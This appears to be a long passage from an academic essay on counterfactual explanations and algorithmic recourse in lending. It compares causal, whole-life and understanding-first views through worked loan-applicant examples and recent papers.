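Plečko and colleagues use a second example to show how large the error can be. A lender approves applicants whose income minus spending is at least 1, in abstract units. One applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so she falls 0.5 short. If income and spending are independent, she needs 0.5 more income.

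Now suppose that each extra unit of income raises spending by $\alpha$ (alpha). If her income goes up by $\delta$, her spending goes up by $\alpha\delta$, and the lender approves when

$$(1 + \delta) - (0.5 + \alpha\delta) \ge 1.$$

Collecting terms gives $0.5 + (1 - \alpha)\delta \ge 1$. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the smallest sufficient increase is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2(1 - \alpha)}.$$

The paper's inequality has a minus sign before $\alpha\delta$ in the second bracket where it should have a plus, but the paper's solution is correct.

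| Extra spending per unit of extra income ($\alpha$) | Extra income needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 or more | no amount is enough |

At $\alpha = 0.8$ the independence assumption understates how much more she needs to earn by a factor of five. If she earned 0.5 more, she would spend 0.4 of it, and the difference would rise only to 0.6. At $\alpha = 1$ she spends every extra unit she earns, so a lender's advice to earn more could never work.

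The direction of the effect matters too. In this model income affects spending but not the reverse, so if she could cut her spending directly, a cut of 0.5 would be enough whatever the value of $\alpha$. The lender could not learn the direction from a correlation between income and spending, because correlation is symmetric.

The calculation also assumes that the applicant's spending will stay the same amount below average at any income. At $\alpha = 0.8$, someone with an income of 1 spends 0.8 on average, and she spends 0.3 less. If she instead started to spend like the average person, the difference between her income and her spending would be a fifth of her income, and she would need an income of 5, an increase of 4 rather than 2.5. To advise her well, the lender has to know both how spending responds to income and how far below average her spending would remain.

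### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The main objection to the causal view is that lenders rarely know how features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that observational data alone cannot reveal the equations or even the causal graph. An experiment would help estimate $\alpha$, since someone could raise a random group's incomes and measure how much more they spent. But Plečko and colleagues show that even unlimited experiments can fail to determine what would have happened to a particular individual.

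Their example is abstract, so let $X$ be 1 for people who take a budgeting course and 0 for everyone else, and let $W$ be an index of savings. The lender approves anyone whose $W$ is at least 1. A background factor $U$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first model,

$$W = X + U$$

for everybody. In the second model the same equation holds for people who have not taken the course, but for those who have, it is

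$$W = X - U.$$

A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric, so $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution. Under both models, about 16 percent of people without the course reach the threshold, compared with 50 percent of people with it. A trial that assigned the course at random would produce the same results whichever model was true.

The two models make opposite predictions for every refused applicant except one whose index is exactly 0. Under the first model, taking the course gets a refused applicant the loan if her index is 0 or above, while under the second it does so if her index is 0 or below. For example, if she has not taken the course and has an index of 0.5, taking it would raise her index to 1.5 under the first model and get her the loan. Under the second, her index would stay at 0.5 and the lender would refuse her again.

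The second model is contrived, since few courses turn the best savers into the worst. But a milder version is plausible, because a budgeting course may well help most the people who save least. A lender that assumed the same benefit for everyone would then offer the course to the wrong applicants, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its ordinary data.

### What partial knowledge can settle

Defenders of the causal view reply first that a lender can do something useful without the full set of equations. Plečko and colleagues describe an earlier approach, by Karimi and others, that starts from a causal diagram and ordinary data. The analyst can then assume that background factors add to the rest of each equation. In the course example, that assumption alone rules out the second model. Alternatively, the analyst can stop predicting the result for this person, but then the advice no longer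 fits her own features. The lender could tell her only that half of all people who take the course reach the threshold, which is true under both models.

Beretta describes this as a general trade-off. Describing correlations takes few assumptions, predicting the effect of an intervention takes more, and saying what would have happened to a particular person takes more still. Many of the added assumptions cannot be tested, so more ambitious causal claims can be defended in fewer situations.

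The objection is much weaker against dependencies that hold by definition or by arithmetic. Starting a new job resets an applicant's tenure, waiting a year adds a year to her age, and cancelling a card reduces her total credit limit. A lender can know these things without running a trial. It is harder to know what she will do with a raise or how much a course will help her, but that difficulty does not excuse a lender that told her to earn $5,000 more and said nothing about staying in her job.

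### Following the same people before and after

The second reply is that a lender can collect better data. Ordinary records show each person once, either with the course or without it. Plečko and colleagues propose following people who acted after the lender refused them and then applied again.

Such a record still doesn't show what would have happened the first time, because other things change in the meantime. In one of their examples, a student skipped her teaching assistants' office hours, scored 0 in an exam and needs 1 to pass. Attending adds exactly 1 point, so if nothing else changed, she would be certain to pass the second time by attending. But the score also depends on ability, stress and sleep, and only ability carries over to the second attempt. Under the distributions they assume, her chance of passing if she attends is one half.

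Their method compares a person's rank among similar people before and after the action. It summarises how the two ranks are related using Kendall's $\tau$ (tau), which is 1 if everyone keeps their rank, 0 if the old and new ranks are unrelated, and negative if ranks tend to reverse. If background factors persist, the first model of the budgeting course has a $\tau$ of 1 and the second a $\tau$ of −1. Researchers cannot determine $\tau$ from ordinary data, but they can from before-and-after records, so they could use such records to tell the two models apart.

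The evidence that this works comes from simulations. Plečko and colleagues used real data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit lines but simulated the before-and-after records. In 100 repetitions, each with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, they tested a check on whether their model of ranks fits the data. The check behaved as it should when the model was right. When they made everyone's rank rise after acting, which breaks the model, the check tended to detect the problem. For such cases they offer another method that learns directly from the paired records. In a test on 50 simulated individuals, its predictions were closer to the truth than those of two alternatives. These results show that the statistics work if the causal diagram, which the researchers drew themselves, is right.

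One of their tests also repeats the problem of acting on features. It sets the share of a person's credit accounts with no late payments to 85 percent. Nobody can erase a late payment that really happened, so someone with seven clean accounts out of ten would have to open ten more and keep them all clean. That would double her number of accounts, another feature in their data. In their diagram, the number of accounts affects the share of clean ones but not the reverse, so the simulated action leaves the number unchanged.

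A lender that tried this in practice would see second applications only from people who acted and came back. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this if the choice to act depends only on recorded features, but not if it depends on something the lender never sees, such as family support. The first applicants would also have to act on advice based on untested assumptions before the lender could learn from their results.

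### Learning the dependencies from data

Several recent methods take a less demanding approach, learning which feature values tend to occur together and steering the search away from combinations that look unnatural.

In *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) describe DANCE, a method that starts from a graph with arrows between features, which experts can draw or an algorithm can learn. In its simplest form, the method predicts each feature from the features that point to it and penalises a counterfactual by the average squared gap between these predictions and the counterfactual's own values. The search weighs this penalty against the usual aims of changing few features, staying close to the original and offering varied suggestions.

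On 140 public datasets, DANCE produced more plausible counterfactuals than seven other methods. Bobek and colleagues compared it with a version that lacked the penalty and found that the penalty raised plausibility by about 20 percent. The penalty also lowered the model's confidence in the new outcome by 10 percent, made the suggestions less varied, and made each one change more features, because altering one feature forces changes in those that depend on it. The gain in plausibility is partly due to how it was measured, since the measure scores each counterfactual against the same kind of learned graph that the search is designed to satisfy.

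Bobek and colleagues state that the graph in these tests is not a causal model. In one of their examples, the algorithm analysed data on wines and learned an arrow from residual sugar to alcohol, with more sugar meaning less alcohol. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, so both depend on how far the wine has fermented, and adding sugar to a finished wine would not remove its alcohol. A winemaker could use such a graph to see that a wine high in both is unusual, but not to predict the effect of changing one of them.

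A practical trial of DANCE also used a graph that marketing experts helped to draw. A model had classified 5,000 email campaigns as poor, and DANCE found a change that reversed the classification for 3,248 of them, or 65 percent. The most common suggestion was to send the email at a different hour. The trial measured changes in the model's predictions, which were only 67 percent accurate, and not whether more people opened the emails.

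Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, use mutual information instead of a graph. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one feature from knowing another. Their method generates counterfactuals in which each pair of features has roughly the same mutual information as in the original data, and a person can freeze any feature she can't or won't change. They tested it on three synthetic datasets and two real ones.

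On a real dataset about adults' incomes, 98 percent of RealAC's counterfactuals changed the model's prediction. RealAC also had the best score for preserving dependencies, 0.838, of the nine methods compared, but its counterfactuals were the furthest from the original people. Arefeen and colleagues describe its dependency score of 0.719 on one synthetic dataset as the best, but their results table shows 0.793 for a method that uses a language model to generate counterfactuals. Only 82 percent of that method's counterfactuals changed the prediction, however, compared with nearly all of RealAC's.

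Mutual information has no direction, so it cannot show whether income drives spending or the reverse. It also cannot show whether spending rises or falls as income rises, because both patterns are equally informative. Matching it doesn't guarantee that exact rules hold, either. The same synthetic dataset has two features that always add up to 100, and Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to preserve such a rule unless someone states it. Many of the dependencies that a lender can be sure of, such as the reset of tenure, are also exact rules.

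A third approach builds the dependencies into the classifier. Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, use a model in which each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on other features and on the class. Their distance measure accounts for correlation, so changing two features together counts as a small step if they usually move together.

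This can help with the loan example. Suppose we treat the first lender's MADs as standard deviations and use the Mahalanobis distance, the most familiar version of this distance. If the correlation between income and years in the job is above 0.25, six more months with a $2,500 raise becomes nearer than a full year at the same pay, which matches the answer under the causal view. But the correlation describes how longer-serving applicants differ from newer ones, so the advice is right only if this applicant's pay will grow in the same way.

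Liao and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals that still work if the person slightly misses the target. They ran 25 trials for each setting on three public datasets, and the main drawback was computing time. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, one solver took about 2 seconds when the classifier treated features as independent and about 870 seconds when it included 18 dependencies. A more direct solver took less than a tenth of a second in both cases, but it sometimes exceeded the one-hour limit when there were 32 features and dependencies were included. They too describe the links as structural dependencies among features rather than as the effects of interventions.

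The applicant therefore cannot learn from any of the three methods how her new job would change her application unless someone who knows about jobs supplies that information. The methods are better at ruling out impossible profiles than at predicting the results of an action.

Even a complete and correct causal model of the lender's features would cover only those features. Suppose the applicant could move to a job that pays $62,000 but comes without health insurance. She would score 62, so the search would count the move as a success. Adding insurance to the model would not change this, because the lender's score does not depend on it. The search could count the loss of insurance against the move only through the penalty it assigns to the action, and the equations that predict her score do not supply that penalty.

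## The view that an explanation must consider the rest of a person's life

That penalty has to come from outside the lender's model, because it depends on what the applicant would gain or lose elsewhere. On the whole-life view, a lender that ignores those gains and losses gives bad advice even if it understands perfectly how the features in its model affect one another. Barocas and colleagues argue for this in a short passage about features that matter in several domains. They point out that a recommendation can be rational for someone whose only goal is a favorable decision from the model, but irrational once her other goals count too. They call the effects of a change on other parts of a person's life spillovers.

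Their simplest example is advice to earn less money, which nobody would want to follow even if doing so improved access to credit. They doubt that a real credit model would learn such a relationship or that the law would allow it, so they turn to a more realistic case. A lender turns a man down and tells him to increase his length of employment. He is thinking of applying for a new job because it has better health insurance, and he can follow the lender's advice only by passing up the better insurance.

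### The job offer and the landlord

Following such advice could cost an applicant more than the loan is worth to her. Suppose the applicant with an income of $40,000 and 3 years in her job has no health cover at work. Another employer offers her $48,000 and health cover worth $6,000 a year to her. The first lender has told her that one more year in her present job would be enough to get the loan. If she stays, she gives up $8,000 in pay and $6,000 in health cover that year, or $14,000 in all. If the loan is worth $4,000 to her, following the advice leaves her $10,000 worse off than taking the new job without the loan.

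In the earlier case of an offer at $62,000, she could have had both the job and the loan, and she only needed to ask the lender. Asking doesn't help here, because she would score 48 in the new job and, at the same pay, would need 2.4 years there to reach 60. She has to choose between the job and an early loan, and nothing in the lender's model is relevant to that choice.

She would probably choose well anyway, since she knows about the offer. Barocas and colleagues expect the man in their example to ignore the lender and go after the better insurance. So when a person can see the spillover, the advice is usually useless rather than harmful. It does more damage when she can't see it, as when the applicant in the earlier example worked extra shifts and lost a childcare subsidy.

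Spillovers can also be good. Barocas and colleagues note that a higher income would improve an applicant's life well beyond her access to credit, so it may be a better goal even when an explanation favours other features. For example, if she is also looking for a flat and the landlord requires an income of $45,000, earning more could help her qualify for it.

| What she does | Lender (score of at least 60) | Landlord (income of at least $45,000) |
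|---|---|---|
| Stays one more year at the same pay | 60, approved | $40,000, refused |
| Earns $5,000 more in her present job | 60, approved | $45,000, accepted |
| Moves to the job at $48,000 | 48, refused | $48,000, accepted |

The raise would get her both the loan and the landlord's approval. But the first lender will tell her about the extra year, and if she waits, she will get the loan and the landlord will turn her down. The second lender would tell her about income, but only because of the scale it happens to use.

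### The problem with several decisions

The search described earlier, for the easiest action that would win approval, concerns a single decision. Barocas and colleagues state the whole-life view only in words, but one can add it to that search by subtracting the good that an action does elsewhere. In notation adapted from Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, the problem becomes

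$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \Big[\, \mathrm{cost}(a) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, s_j(a) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x(a)) = 1.$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to a person with features $x$, and $x(a)$ is what her features become after action $a$, including any changes this causes in her other features. The lender's model $h$ returns 1 for approval. The sum runs over $m$ other decisions about her. The spillover $s_j(a)$ is 1 if the action turns a refusal in decision $j$ into an acceptance, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The weight $w_j$ is the value to her of a favourable result in that decision.

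If every weight on the applicant's other decisions is zero, the sum disappears and only the search for one decision remains. In this sense the decision-only view is a special case of the whole-life view. Defenders of the decision-only view could object that a lender that doesn't mention her other decisions is leaving her to judge their value, not setting it at zero. That is fair when the lender sends her many options. But when it sends only one, it has already ranked the options, and ignoring her other decisions gives the same ranking as setting their weights to zero.

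Suppose the lender's rule stays the same and waiting another year for the loan would cost her $1,000. Working extra shifts would get her the loan now, but she dislikes the hours enough that she would be $2,500 worse off even after the pay. With all weights at zero, she should wait. If the flat is worth $2,000 to her, the net cost of the shifts falls to $500 and she should take them. If she would also lose the $6,000 childcare subsidy, the net cost rises to $6,500 and she should wait.

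The formula still has a flaw, because it requires the lender to approve the loan. In the case of the job offer, it would compare only ways of getting the loan and leave out the option of going without it. We can fix this by dropping the requirement and treating the loan as one more favourable result, with a weight of $4,000. Staying in the old job then scores 4,000 − 14,000 = −10,000 relative to leaving, so the best advice is to take the new job.

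Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, similarly propose an upper limit on the cost of the changes that a decision maker recommends. If even the easiest set of changes exceeds the limit, the person would receive a notice that describes the changes and warns her that they are probably too onerous. They don't say how to set the limit. In the formula, the limit would be what the decision is worth to her, here $4,000.

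### Plans that depend on several decisions

A sum of separate weights treats each decision as valuable in its own right, but people often want one decision for the sake of another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, needs the car to reach a well-paid job, and needs the job to support a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the plan fails. The loan might be worth $4,000 to someone who wants a newer car, and many times that to someone who can't take a job without one.

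Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue for recourse on the grounds that people plan years ahead, and that planning makes sense only if people can expect to find out what went wrong and fix it. Someone who knows how to get an unfavourable decision reversed can keep pursuing her goals after a refusal. They call this ability to act over long periods "temporally extended agency" and consider it part of a good life.

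They also argue that recourse is valuable for more than reversing a single decision. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who observed that a friend is someone who would favour you in a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Recourse is similar, in their view, because a person who has it can count on a remedy for future refusals, and so has less reason to live in fear of them. For those who prefer to start from human dignity, they add that dignity in the Kantian tradition rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, which also requires planning.

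They cite a study from New Jersey, where public transport is poor, to show how much one adverse decision can affect the rest of a person's life. Of the people whose driving licences had been suspended, 42 percent reported losing their jobs. Among those who lost a job and found another, 88 percent reported earning less.

Much of this argument is compatible with the decision-only view. People need reliable facts about the rules to make plans, and "one more year in your job" is such a fact. The argument supports the whole-life view only when the advice for one decision defeats the plan the decision was meant to serve. If the applicant wants the loan to buy a car and drive to the new job, telling her to stay in the old one defeats the purpose of the loan. A lender that justifies recourse by its value for planning can hardly count that advice as a success.

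Planning over years also requires rules that stay the same, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano favour promises like the one described earlier, with or without an expiry date. They also consider a principle from European criminal law, under which the milder of the old and new rules applies. If a university raised the grades it requires after telling a student what she needed, she could still get in under the old requirement. If it lowered them, everyone would benefit.

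### Advice that one person cannot follow all at once

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano criticise the assumption that a person who can change either of two features can change both together. Someone might be able to raise her level of education by leaving work, taking out student loans and doing a master's degree. Or she might be able to pay down her debts by working overtime. A program that checks the feasibility of each change separately could recommend both, even if the combination is impossible for her.

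The same problem arises between decisions. Their example is a researcher who has applied for academic jobs and received no offers. She asks the research universities what would have helped, and they tell her to publish more, in more prestigious places. The small liberal arts colleges tell her to stop publishing and build a longer record of undergraduate teaching. Following one set of advice would prevent her from following the other.

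Such a conflict could arise because she has too little time or because the employers want opposite things. Suppose she has 100 free days before the next round of hiring, and would need 70 to write enough papers and 60 to improve her teaching record. She could do either but not both, and another 30 days would solve the problem. But if the colleges count further publications against her, extra time will not help, because no single record would satisfy both kinds of employer.

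A hiring committee could not discover either obstacle by studying its own criteria, even if it understood how those criteria affect one another. But the researcher has asked both kinds of employer and can see that their answers conflict, which makes the example a weaker objection to the decision-only view. An applicant for credit usually knows less, because she has a letter from the lender but nothing from the landlord she has yet to approach. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect similar dilemmas in many other areas of life, though they describe only the academic job market.

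They suggest measuring distance only through combinations of features that can occur together, and acknowledge that modellers would need to know much more about how features interact. This remedy would help with the master's degree and the overtime if one model uses both education and debt, but it would not help the researcher, whose difficulty comes from the combination of two employers' criteria.

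### Judging advice by what a person can do and be

The weights in the formula have so far stood for what the applicant wants. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose a different standard, the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen. It measures how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. Sen calls being healthy, being educated or cycling to work "functionings". A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, so someone who could cycle to work but prefers the bus still has that capability.

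People differ in how much they can do with the same resources. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien give the example of someone with depression, who may need more resources than others to reach the same level of motivation. Capabilities also affect one another, so a change in one can spill over into others. A person who spends heavily on education may have less left for her health, and poor health may make it harder for her to get around. Her education may also help her take part in politics.

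Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue that recommendations shouldn't simply follow people's preferences, because people can't always act on their preferences and recommendations may themselves change them. They give the example of a woman who doesn't regard further education as an option because her community would frown on it. A lender that asked for her preferences would leave education out of its recommendations. On the capability approach, the community's disapproval is itself a limit on what she can do.

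They separate the question of which recommendations a person can follow from which would most improve people's lives, and say that researchers often neglect the latter. Their tentative answer is to favour changes in income, education and health, because people with more of these are usually freer to do other things. For the applicant with the landlord, a lender following this rule would recommend the raise over the extra year, and could do so without knowing anything about her other plans.

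This rule of thumb can fail in particular cases, though. It would recommend the raise even to the applicant who would lose her childcare subsidy. It also doesn't help when the changes it favours conflict, as when someone has to give up income for two years to get a degree. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien acknowledge that the capability approach will not settle every dispute. It identifies what the weights should measure but not how large they should be.

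### Methods that come close

A search of the technical literature, including papers from 2025 and 2026, found no method that chooses the best action for one person across decisions in different areas of life. Several similar methods are easy to mistake for one.

Khotanlou and colleagues model many applicants and many lenders. Each lender can take only a limited number of people, and a central planner matches applicants to lenders so that the changes applicants must make are as easy as possible overall. But the planner matches each applicant with at most one lender. If the landlord were added to the model, the planner would match the applicant with either him or a lender, and an action that satisfied both would count for no more than one that satisfied only one of them. *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) deals with spillovers onto other people. In its main example, based on the prisoner's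 dilemma, the best recommendation for one person leaves another worse off and lowers their combined benefit.

The most similar mathematical work is on predictive multiplicity, where several equally accurate models give different decisions about the same person. Since a lender might switch from one of these models to another, researchers look for a change that would get the applicant approved under all of them. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) considers two classifiers, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses the most accurate of several models trained on the same data.

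Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, allows the models to be of quite different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. The search is for

$$\min_{x'} \max_{i} \ \ell(h_i(x'), 1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \delta,$$

where $x'$ is the applicant's altered features, $c(x, x')$ is the cost of the change and $\delta$ is the most she can afford. The loss $\ell$ falls as model $h_i$ gives her a higher score. The search therefore raises the lowest score that any of the models gives her, within her budget.

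The mathematics also works with the lender's rule and the landlord's rule in place of the competing models. The nearest point that satisfies both is $5,000 more income. Its distance is 0.5 on the first lender's scale, twice that of the extra year that satisfies the lender alone. Jabbari's experiments on one synthetic and five real datasets similarly show that, for a given budget, requiring acceptance by more diverse models can substantially reduce the success rate. Jabbari also points out that the models' approval regions may not overlap at all, as with the researcher who gets opposite advice from two kinds of employer.

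The borrowed method would still be unsuited to the whole-life view. Preparing for the least favourable model makes sense when a lender might use any one of several. Here, though, the lender and the landlord will both decide about the applicant, and she may prefer to lose the flat rather than work the extra shifts. In each round, Jabbari's algorithm puts more weight on the models that are currently hardest to satisfy, whereas the whole-life view would weight each decision by its value to her. The method also can't account for effects that aren't decisions about her, such as the loss of health cover.

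Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use the phrase "multiple predictive models" in yet another way, to mean systems that combine several predictions into a single decision about a person. For instance, a firm might decide whether to send a customer an offer by multiplying the chance that she will buy something by the amount she would probably spend.

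### What one lender can be expected to do

Barocas and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection to the whole-life view, that a decision maker lacks information about a person's many other goals and the features that matter to them. The lender doesn't know about the job offer, the landlord or the subsidy, and could find out only by intruding on her privacy.

Defenders of the decision-only view answer that the lender can send several options and let the applicant choose. That answer works here too. She can set the weights in the formula herself, and the lender never has to learn about her health cover.

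Technical work is starting to take more of a person's life into account. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) starts from the point that different changes suit people with different circumstances and priorities. Its method learns a probability distribution over the alternatives open to a person, so a lender can draw as many as it likes instead of getting only a few separate counterfactuals. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets the person state which features she can change and which of those are easier for her to change. Someone about to change employers could use this to rule out advice that depends on her staying.

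With a menu of this kind, the whole-life view and the decision-only view nearly agree, but they still differ on how the lender chooses the options. Suppose the first lender offers the applicant a choice between one more year in her job and eleven more months with a raise of $417. Both would bring her score to 60, and both would make her give up the new job. A useful menu needs options that affect the rest of her life differently, and distance between features is a poor guide to that. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend options that differ in the time and resources they require. They found that only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in a survey required any diversity. They also warn that having too many options may make it harder for a person to choose any of them.

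The applicant also can't weigh effects she doesn't know about. She may not know that her subsidy stops at $43,000 or that landlords in her area want an income of $45,000. A lender can mention such facts without asking her anything, because they are the same for everyone. Even the decision-only view allows a warning about benefits, and the lender could add that a higher income may help with renting. This is much less demanding than solving the full problem for each applicant, and it covers the cases where ignorance does the most harm. But the lender must know which features commonly count in other decisions, and in which direction.

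### Whether this turns an explanation into life advice

Another objection is that the rest of the applicant's life is not the lender's business. She asked why it refused her and received guidance about her career. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, make a similar complaint about recourse in general. They say it advises people on how to change their lives to satisfy a model, and that it relies on hidden and often overly simple assumptions about those lives. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that organisations can use recommendations to steer people's finances and education. A lender that also advised on housing and health insurance would have even more scope to do this.

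Defenders of the whole-life view can reply that the lender already gives life advice. "One more year in your job would have been enough" is a statement about her working life, and she will probably read it as a suggestion. According to Barocas and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation is meant to offer advice about what it would be rational to change. If so, a lender that leaves out the side effects is still giving advice, but with less information.

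This reply is right about many counterfactuals but not about all explanations. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a system flags a card payment because it took place abroad, and would not have flagged it otherwise. The cardholder learns why the system flagged the payment, but nobody is suggesting that she should not have travelled. Likewise, a lender could tell the applicant that her income and years in the job gave her 55 of the 60 points she needed, without suggesting what to do about either.

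Sullivan and Verreault-Julien offer a better reply. They argue that recourse is a kind of recommendation, not an explanation, and should meet the standards for good recommendations. Karimi and colleagues had already distinguished the question "Why was I rejected?" from "What can I do?", and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude that the answers need different tests. An explanation should help the person understand the decision, while a recommendation should help her achieve something she values, even if it leaves out the factor that counted most against her.

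If the lender sends the explanation and the recommendation separately, the whole-life view applies only to the recommendation and no longer sets a standard for explanations. The separation also leaves part of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's complaint unanswered. They argue that recourse puts the responsibility for a refusal on the person and assumes that the model is fair. Advice that took careful account of her job, housing and health insurance would still be about what she should change, and would give her no reason to ask whether the lender should count years in a job at all.

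## The view that an explanation should give the true reason, and whether there is one

An applicant has to know that a lender counts years in a job, and how much they affected its decision, before she can ask whether it should count them. The understanding-first view holds that the main purpose of an explanation is to provide that knowledge. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who named the view, contrast it with the "recourse-first" view, which prefers explanations people can act on, and argue that understanding is ethically the better aim.

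In their main example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Age weighed most in the decision, and the change in age is also the one nearest to the decision boundary. But nobody can become younger, so a bank that prioritizes recourse mentions debt and income instead. The applicant may then spend years paying off debts without learning that the main problem was being close to retirement.

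Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply to the argument, described in the previous section, that recourse is valuable because it lets people plan. They say understanding helps with planning too, since it is useful to know which possibilities are closed. Someone who learns that age was the main obstacle can stop counting on the bank, or ask whether it should judge people by their age. Regulation B's rule against leaving out a principal reason also supports telling people about such obstacles.

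### Who has to change

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh complain that recourse shifts responsibility onto the person who was refused. To illustrate this, they imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke safety rules by using flammable materials. The tenants ask why it spread so quickly. The landlord could truthfully answer that it would not have spread if they had installed several fountain walls instead of keeping furniture and books along the walls. The tenants could even follow this advice in their next home. But they need the explanation about the building materials, which doesn't tell them what to do differently but does give them good grounds for a claim against the landlord.

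The authors admit that the example is a bit silly. It works because the landlord is plainly at fault, and they accept that the person being decided about is sometimes responsible. A bank that refuses someone with very large debts may have done nothing wrong. But the applicant can't tell from advice about debt whether the bank's model is fair, because the advice would read the same either way.

Advice can also reflect values that the recipient doesn't share. A recommendation to cut non-essential spending may treat church donations or family gatherings as non-essential. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan also leaves out discrimination in hiring and the barriers to retraining.

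Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think some explanations should therefore mention social causes. For instance, systems that allocate healthcare can be racially biased because their training data come from a society in which Black patients had less access to care. This part of their view is harder to carry out. They say they are concerned with questions about the model, not the world, but the history of unequal care is not in the model. Whoever writes the explanation would have to add it, which would take much the same knowledge of the world that makes the causal view demanding.

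### Choosing a convenient truth

Since any refusal has so many counterfactuals, a company can look through them until it finds one it likes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their data collection or analysis until a result looks statistically significant. A company could hide bias this way, or give one explanation to the applicant and an incompatible one to somebody else.

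The number of options grows quickly. Suppose an applicant fails ten yes-or-no tests, and passing any three of them would have been enough. The lender could truthfully name any three, which gives it $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ equally short letters to choose from. If one of the tests concerns age, $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ of the letters don't mention it. A lender that picked a letter at random would leave age out 70 percent of the time, and a lender that wanted to hide it could do so every time.

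As a safeguard, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that designers of explanation methods register their assumptions in advance and keep to them, even if the resulting explanation doesn't suit its recipient. They also want researchers to move away from interfaces that let people explore a model's counterfactuals in real time, except to find advice. The first proposal would stop a lender from tailoring its choice to each applicant, though the lender could still register a method that tends to produce convenient letters. The second seems too broad. Hacking is a problem because one party picks what the other sees, but an applicant who can enter a younger age herself will discover what the letter left out.

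They would still allow advice, but they propose that people always get an explanation aimed at understanding and that anything else be labelled a recommendation. This fits well with the separation Sullivan and Verreault-Julien proposed, though it requires the lender to know which explanation gives the real reason.

### Whether the model has one reason

In the Centre for Innovation's *Counterfactual explanations*, Julia Boers supposes that a company's algorithm has rejected a job applicant, and looks for the true reason, which she calls the "ground truth". She writes that something in the algorithm must have directly caused the result, either one feature or a combination of features.

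In one sense there is always a true reason. For the applicant in the running example, the complete reason is the calculation that gave her 55 points when she needed 60. But the lender may have to give a shorter one. More income, another year in the job or a mixture of the two would have been enough, and the rule doesn't mark any of these as the real reason. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, reproduces a similar case. Someone refused credit could have succeeded by going from five credit cards to three, by reducing a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or by opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

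Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, but they distinguish "a reason" from the core reasons. The moon's gravity has some effect on an apple falling from a tree, but someone who wants to understand the fall needs to know about the ripening stem and the Earth's gravity. Similarly, they argue, some features are central to a decision and others are peripheral. They suggest several ways to find the central ones, such as looking for features that matter across decisions about many people, or preferring counterfactuals that are close to the decision boundary or change few features.

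In their example of the 65-year-old, the feature that weighed most is also the one in the nearest counterfactual, but this isn't always so. In the running example, the first lender's nearest counterfactual concerned years in the job. Income weighed most when the lender compared the applicant with people who had just passed, while years in the job weighed most when it compared her with all applicants. Among the ten equal tests, none is more central than the others.

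The distinction between core and peripheral reasons is sound when one factor dominates, as age does for the 65-year-old, and a letter that omits such a factor is misleading on almost any measure. When several factors have similar weight, the choice of a core reason depends on how importance is measured, which the model doesn't determine. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of finding core reasons, and say that researchers should use other methods if counterfactual ones prove unsuited to it.

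### Impossible counterfactuals as evidence

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's view leads them to defend some counterfactuals that researchers on recourse try hard to avoid. They argue that a counterfactual describing an impossible person, such as someone who gains weight while their body mass index falls, can be legitimate and even necessary. If the designers trained the model in a way that lets it treat weight and body mass index as unconnected, an accurate account of the model has to reflect that. If they prevented such combinations during training, the explanation should exclude them too.

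Much of the technical work has taken the opposite approach. In 2019, Laugel and colleagues warned of "unjustified" counterfactuals, which lie in regions that a model classifies as approved without support from real, correctly classified cases. Pawelczyk and his co-authors compared methods that look for the smallest change with one that stays close to real cases. One of their examples is a 36-year-old rejected by a credit model, who had made three payments 30 to 59 days late, none 60 to 89 days late, and four at least 90 days late.

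The first method's suggested changes included having −0.13 property loans. The second method's were one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The method that stayed close to real cases removed all the late payments and raised the person's income slightly.

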